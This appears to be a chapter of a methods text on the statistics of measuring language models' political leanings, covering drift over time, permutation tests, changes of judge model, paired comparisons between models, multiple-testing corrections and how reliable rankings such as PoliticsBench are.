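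Some charts make a sudden step look like a gradual trend. Vasilyev plotted the average difference between answers against the number of days separating them, and Mistral's curve kept rising. With a step after day 14 of 30, the two answers fall on opposite sides of it in 3% of pairs one day apart, half of pairs ten days apart, and all pairs 16 or more days apart. The curve would therefore rise even if the scores were flat before and after the step.

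Other models tested over the same period can serve as a control. Cen and colleagues saw a sudden change in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October 2024 that appeared in no other model's plots. It coincided with a switch from the May snapshot to the August one. If every model's answers change on the same day, the cause is more likely to be the researcher's own code, prompts or scorer.

A *permutation test* shows how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether a service is really running a given model, lists the steps. The researcher pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the gap. After many repeats, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. If there are too many possible shuffles to try, *Finding Distributions that Differ,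 with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the usual formula for a random sample of them:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (number of shuffles + 1)

Vasilyev used an exact permutation test for Claude Sonnet 5, which reported a different knowledge cutoff on six of 29 days. Of the 475,020 ways to choose six days from 29, only about 190 gave a gap in the reform scores as large as the observed one, so p was 0.0004. With three days on each side, there are 20 possible splits, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four days on each side, there are 70 splits and the minimum is 0.029.

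A permutation test assumes that the shuffled units are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Answers from the same day or the same stem resemble one another, so the researcher should shuffle whole days or whole stems. Shuffling blocks of consecutive days also allows for some of the resemblance between neighbouring days. If two versions are tested on the same items, the researcher can instead randomly swap the "old" and "new" labels within each item.

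### Days picked after seeing the data

If a researcher picks the five lowest from 30 days of scores and tests whether they are lower than the rest, the permutation test will always return the smallest possible one-sided p-value, 1 in 142,506, even if the scores are pure noise. This is because the researcher has already picked the most extreme possible split. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls using the same data to choose a question and then answer it *double dipping*.

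Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, explain that an ordinary z-test is invalid when the date of the suspected change was chosen using the same data. Even if nothing has changed, the test statistic no longer follows the normal distribution the test assumes.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, simulated data with a real change in two of several measures and tested the others for a change at the date a detection program had found. Ordinary tests with a nominal 10% error rate gave at least one false alarm in 33% of simulations with five measures and 99% with 40. Most of these false alarms probably come from running many tests rather than from choosing the date, because testing 38 unchanged measures separately at 10% would give at least one false alarm 98% of the time even at a date fixed in advance. A study that tracks dozens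 of questionnaire items and looks for the day they changed has both problems.

One solution is to include the search in the test. Peng and colleagues shuffle the days, find the largest gap over all possible dates in each shuffled series, and compare the largest gap in the real series with those. Another is to confirm the finding on new data. Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight traits because they had shifted most in the preliminary run, then wrote new stems for the main experiments. The self-interest shift shrank from 18 points to 12, as expected if the large first result was partly luck.

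Choosing the dates to compare by something other than the scores also helps. Vasilyev's test of Sonnet's six days was fair because those days were identified from the model's reported knowledge cutoff, not its scores. His split of the Claude Opus 5 data at the release of Opus 5.5 is much better than testing the days he had picked out, but it isn't fully independent of the scores, because they had visibly returned to normal on that date.

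Continuous monitoring adds another chance of a false alarm at every check. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied a z-test at the 5% level after each new observation and got false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. A test designed for constant checking, which accumulates evidence against "no change" and limits the total risk of a false alarm, gave false alarms in 3% of streams.

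### When the judge changes instead

When a language model scores written answers, switching to a new version of that judge can change the scores in a way that looks like drift in the model being tested. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

Zhang and Yang measured the shift between judge versions by having old and new judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small reference set and 0.73 on a larger pool. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments remained specific to each proposal. A judge like that would pass a null test but miss almost any real drift. The size of these shifts may differ for value probes, since research proposals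 are not political opinions, but the direction of the next judge's shift is clearly hard to predict.

Kaplan argues that using one unchanged judge to score both versions cancels the judge's biases, but this works only for constant biases, not for those that depend on something the new version has changed. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, even the stronger judges changed about 13% of their verdicts when an answer contained harmless padding. If a new version writes longer replies, such a judge's scores could show a change in values when only the length has changed.

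The simplest protection is to save every answer and have one judge score the old and new ones together. For continuous monitoring, Li adds a fixed set of answers with human scores, called *anchors*, and has the current judge keep rescoring them. The tested model can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every fifth new item, the method detected a real change of Gemini judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20th item, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. In a simulation with a much harsher new judge, the monitor with the smaller set attributed the change to the tested system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

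## Comparing the values of two or more models

The paired design that shows whether one model has changed also works for comparing two different models. In many published comparisons, each model is instead run once and the models are ranked by score. This ranking can be wrong even when every run worked correctly.

### How often one run gets the order wrong

Four points suggest that rankings based on a single run are fragile. A model's scores vary between runs, and the differences between models are often small compared with that variation. Rewording a test changes some models' scores more than others, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't cancel the error. And a ranking is correct only if it puts every pair of models in the right order.

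The evidence supports all four, although the distance between models depends on which ones a study includes. Sakhawat and colleagues reported run-to-run spreads of about 0.2 to 1.0 points on the Political Compass. On the Swiss questionnaire that Barmettler used, the leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3% on average) than politicians of the same party did (88.6%). In the English test reported in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all scored between −5.65 and −5.72 on the economic axis. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the prompt wording that moved Mistral furthest left moved GPT-3.5 furthest right.

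Suppose two models truly differ by 0.3 points and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71, and the models come out in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging 20 runs of each lowers the standard deviation of the difference to 0.16 and the error rate to about 3%.

Suppose each model also has its own wording effect, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. One run per model then ranks the models in the wrong order about 39% of the time, and 20 runs of a single wording reduce that only slightly. The table shows how often the order is wrong for several true gaps between the models.

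| True gap | 1 run each, no wording effect | 1 run each, with wording effect | 20 runs of one wording | 1 run of each of 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 39% | 36% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 33% | 28% | 2% |
| 1 | 8% | 18% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The last three columns assume that the two models' wording effects are unrelated. If the effects correlate at 0.5, the 11% in the top row falls to about 7%.

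Comparing more models makes the problem worse. If ten identical models each took the test once, with run and wording effects of the same size, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 2.4 points. A chart of the results would still show one model as the most left-wing and another as the most right-wing.

### What PoliticsBench can support

*PoliticsBench*, from March 2026, shows why comparing models' average scores requires looking at the spread of those scores. Eight models acted out 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over police cameras, in four stages of growing pressure. Three judge models scored the replies on ten traits, and these scores were combined into one score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The standard errors and intervals below are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

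| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.64 | 19.84 | 4.4 | 29.4 to 47.9 |
| GPT | 29.11 | 8.13 | 1.8 | 25.3 to 32.9 |
| Claude | 24.79 | 12.98 | 2.9 | 18.7 to 30.9 |
| Grok | −7.81 | 30.83 | 6.9 | −22.2 to 6.6 |

GPT's score is 16 standard errors from zero, so GPT clearly leans left on this scale. Grok's is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.27. The paper reports this p-value but also describes Grok as falling on the right side with a score of −22.7, and another of its tables gives −17.84. Quoting either of these larger figures without the test would make Grok look right-leaning, which the evidence doesn't support.

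Grok's average also doesn't show how mixed its positions were. It opposed a carbon tax and a $25 minimum wage, but in the camera scenario it defended privacy against the police. Its scores varied almost four times as much between scenarios as GPT's did.

Grok scored further right than GPT. The gap is 36.9 points, more than five times its standard error of about 7.1. The data are therefore enough to order the two models, but not to establish whether Grok's score is positive or negative.

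The sign also depends on whether zero means neutral. The judges gave a deliberately balanced reply an average score of +15.5. If 15.5 were the midpoint, Grok would be clearly to the right of it (p ≈ 0.003) and the other seven models to the left. One balanced reply is too little evidence to move the midpoint with confidence, but it shows that a p-value against zero tests only whether a score differs from zero, which may not be neutral.

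The order of the seven left-leaning models is much less certain. The largest gap among them, between Llama and Claude, is 13.9 points, with a p-value of about 0.01 before any correction for the 21 pairs. Claude is the seventh most left-wing of the eight models in the table of means and standard deviations but the most left-wing in the table of trait scores, which seems to include additional stages. Nearly half of the 28 pairs of models change order between the two tables, though Grok comes last in both.

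### Comparing models on the same questions

The PoliticsBench calculations above treat the models' scores as unrelated because the published tables don't give the score for each scenario. A *paired comparison* uses more of the information by analysing the differences between two models on the same items and configurations, as the test for a version change does. Here is an invented example with six wordings of a test.

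| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3.1 | −4.2 | −2.6 | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.5 | −3.60 |
| Model B | −2.7 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −3.8 | −3.12 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.48 |

An unpaired test on the two groups of six scores shows no significant difference between the models (p ≈ 0.22), because each model's scores vary so much between wordings. The difference between the two models varies far less from one wording to the next, so a paired test on the same data gives p ≈ 0.003.

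Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this standard method to the testing of language models, at a time when most reports simply printed the highest score in bold. If two models' scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B and their answers to the same questions correlate at r, the difference has the standard error

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

When two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. Miller's example gives a reduction of one third, but the covariance stated there implies one half. If the models react to a rewording in opposite ways, r is negative and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one. The wider interval is correct because the gap between such models depends on the wording.

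In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In one example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing, and with one answer per problem, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the effect of some problems being harder for every model, while averaging reduces the effect of each model's own randomness.

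Wang's data come entirely from questions with right answers. Political statements have no right answers, so they aren't easy or hard in the same way, but most models lean the same way on the same statements, so pairing the models' answers by statement should help there too. Each study has to measure how much it helps.

Wang also explains why one error bar per model isn't enough. Two versions of one model may give nearly the same answers, so a small gap between them can be reliable, while the same gap between unrelated models could be noise. Comparing error bars by eye is also misleading. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 0.2, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 0.78 apart, but a difference of about 0.55 is already significant. Publishing an interval for each difference is better.

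### Clusters and missing sources of error

A paired test is still unreliable if it treats related answers, such as answers to paraphrases of one statement, as independent. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for correlation within each group of related answers. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one.

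The right cluster depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. A researcher can resample whole configurations to support the claim that model A would also score further left than model B under other wordings. Claiming that the gap would hold for other political statements requires resampling statements, as *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* does. A claim about both wordings and statements needs both kinds of resampling. Wang's analysis does not use clustering.

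*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much error the usual calculation misses by ignoring the choice of prompt and judge. In the April 2026 version, the usual standard errors were 43% too small for a safety test and 57% too small for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Kaplan summarises the finding as 40 to 60%. If a study reports a difference with p = 0.05 and its standard error is too small by that much, the correct p-value is between about 0.24 and 0.43.

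Confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt get worse with more data of the same kind, as with 100 runs of one wording. Messing simulated this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the target 78% of the time. On a task that rated ideology on a numerical scale, the figure was 49%.

Messing also reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests 17 models on computer tasks. The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation between *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Messing's tests mostly measure ability or use models to judge text, so the 40 to 60% may not hold for a political questionnaire. But a questionnaire with only one wording leaves out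 the same kind of error.

### Testing many pairs at once

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were identical, a researcher who tested every pair at the 5% level would get about two false positives on average and have a 60% chance of at least one. The simplest protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0011. Detecting a gap of a given size then takes about twice as many runs.

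*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* applies this correction to comparisons between languages. It compares each model's scores between every pair of 14 languages, 91 pairs in all, so the significance threshold is about 0.0005. Many pairs still differed significantly, and the number grew with model size.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results instead of the chance of any false finding. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and counts every result up to that point as significant. For the five p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.039 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four are significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first would be. Barmettler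 used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across 30 main tests, which raised the p-value for the shift between the questionnaire and the referenda from 0.008 to 0.017.

After correction for multiple comparisons, results like those for Hanna and Hanna's 55 pairs rarely give a clear ranking. If three models score −4.0, −3.5 and −3.0 and the design can detect a gap of 0.7 points, the test can distinguish the first model from the third, but not the second from either of them. A numbered list would hide this, so it's better to show which pairs the test could distinguish.

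A researcher with one planned question, such as whether model A scores further left than model B, needs only one test and no correction for multiple comparisons. They do need a correction if they test all 45 pairs among ten models and then report A and B because that pair differed most.

### When another test gives another order

Even a perfectly precise ranking of models may change with the test. Gan, Dong and Li (*BiAxisBias*, May 2026) gave eight models the same 200 statements about social stereotypes in four formats, each modelled on an existing bias test. Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 changed order at least once, and 8 of those still reversed when the researchers ignored gaps of less than one percentage point. In five of them, the interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in one format and entirely below it in another, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

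The other 19 pairs kept the same order in all four formats. If each format had ordered the models at random, only three or four pairs would have done so. The models therefore have a fairly consistent order, and a single format shows part of it.

Rewording affected the order of the models much less than changing the format did. Across five equivalent wordings, each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points, but four of the wordings each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models relative to the average. The fifth reversed four pairs, mostly in the middle of the ranking.

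Gan and colleagues also compared ways of distributing 200 answers per model across prompts, using the average over 360 prompts as the reference. When all the answers came from one prompt, 20.6% of the pairs of models were in the wrong order. This fell to 12.1% when the answers were spread over four kinds of prompt, and to 4.8% when they were spread randomly over all the prompts. Since the number of answers stayed the same, the improvement came from the variety of prompts. The study measures stereotypes, not political positions, and how often pairs reverse in a political test will depend on how far apart its models are.

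The language of a test can have a similar effect. Among the five models in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, four or five of the ten pairs, depending on the axis, reversed their English order in Spanish or French. Some of these pairs were almost tied in English, such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which were 0.064 points apart on the social axis. The gaps between models changed even more than their order. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 were 0.06 points apart on the economic axis in English and 6.6 points apart in French.

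Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten leading models, and eight of the tests detected bias. Those eight tests ranked the models very differently, with a Kendall's W of 0.07. This measure of agreement is 1 when all the rankings match and averages about 0.12 for random rankings in this design.

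Guey and colleagues think the tests measure different things. When they added six weaker models, some tests became more reliable, but the tests' rankings of the models agreed no better. I find the evidence for that explanation weaker than the evidence for the disagreement. The tests have only 12 to 40 items each, and several remained unreliable even with the weaker models, so noise could hide some real agreement. The researchers also note that their design could detect only fairly strong agreement. Either way, none of these tests can show which of the ten models are more biased in general.

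### What a single run can show

Single-run comparisons are often defensible because many published conclusions don't depend on small gaps. With the run and wording effects used above, a model whose true score is −3 would score to the right of zero less than once in 10,000 single runs. Two models whose true scores differ by two points would come out in the wrong order about 4% of the time.

All five models in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* scored left of centre on the economic axis in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language scored on the libertarian side. The signs of the scores also stayed the same across the repeated answers that Törnberg and Schimmel collected and across Vasilyev's five chatbot configurations.

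Barmettler concludes from the variance shares reported by Sakhawat and colleagues that relative comparisons are robust. The argument is good for the models as a group but weaker for any particular pair. If model identity explains 90% of the variance between single runs and the models' true scores are roughly normally distributed, a single run of each model will still put about 10% of randomly chosen pairs in the wrong order. Among 26 models, that is about 33 of the 325 pairs, and most of them will be pairs with close scores, whose order readers can't guess in advance.

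The direction of a lean can also change from one test to another. In tests by Guey and colleagues, models mostly favoured women when forced to choose between equally qualified job candidates, but mostly followed male stereotypes in free writing. More runs of either test would only have made that test's result more certain. A single run can therefore support a broad statement about a strong lean on one test, but not a claim that the lean would appear on every test.

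### Matching the design to the claim

| Claim | Example | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Model A leans left on this test | Several configurations, an interval that excludes the midpoint, and a reason to treat the midpoint as neutral |
| Quadrant | Model A is left-libertarian | The same evidence on both axes |
| Order of two models | Model A is further left than model B | Identical items and configurations, and a paired interval that excludes zero |
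| Full ranking | Model A is the most left-wing of ten | Paired tests of A against each of the other nine, with a correction, and of every pair if the study ranks them all |
| Size of a gap | Model A is two points further left | A narrow interval for the difference, and a second test if the claim goes beyond the first |
| No important difference | Models A and B are equally far left | A margin set in advance, and an interval that lies inside it |
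| Change over time | Model A has moved right since March | Both versions on the same items, a null test, and baseline runs spread over several days |

Large effects need less data than the table may suggest. If a score is several points from the midpoint, one run in each of a few varied configurations can be enough to show its sign. Ranking models with close scores takes much more work, and for some purposes it isn't worth doing, because a gap of 0.3 points on a 20-point axis may not matter to any user.

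Comparing how much two models have changed requires a separate test. Suppose model A moved 0.5 points to the right and model B moved 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. A's change is significant (p = 0.01) and B's is not (p = 0.13), but this doesn't show that only A moved, or even that A moved more than B. The two changes differ by 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28 (p = 0.48). If every set of runs is similarly noisy, detecting a difference between two changes takes twice as many runs per version as detecting a single change of the same size.

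### A design for three models

For example, a researcher wants to compare models A, B and C on the economic axis of the Political Compass. Before collecting any data, she writes down the three pairs of models she will test and chooses 20 English configurations that balance the instruction wording, option order and answer symbols. She requests dated snapshots at the same temperature and presents each statement in a separate session. Each model completes every configuration twice, and she mixes the order of the requests so that all three models run throughout the same week. The 62 statements, 20 configurations, two runs and three models require 7,440 requests in total.

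For each configuration, she averages each model's two runs and subtracts one model's average from the other's, which gives 20 differences for each pair of models. With three pairs, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 1.7%, so she calculates 98.3% intervals. If the run standard deviation is 0.5, the wording standard deviation is 0.6 and the models' wording effects correlate at 0.5, each pair's mean difference has a standard error of about 0.17, and she can reliably detect a gap of about 0.6 points.

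Suppose A averages −4.0, B −3.7 and C −1.9.

| Pair | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −0.3 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| A minus C | −2.1 | −2.6 to −1.6 |
| B minus C | −1.8 | −2.3 to −1.3 |

A and B could differ by as much as 0.8 points, so she can't call them equal. If the true gap is 0.3 points, she would need about 70 configurations to detect it reliably while testing all three pairs. From her 20 configurations, she can report, "Models A and B both scored between 1.3 and 2.6 points further left than model C on the economic axis of the Political Compass, tested in 20 English configurations during one week. The test did not establish an order between A and B."
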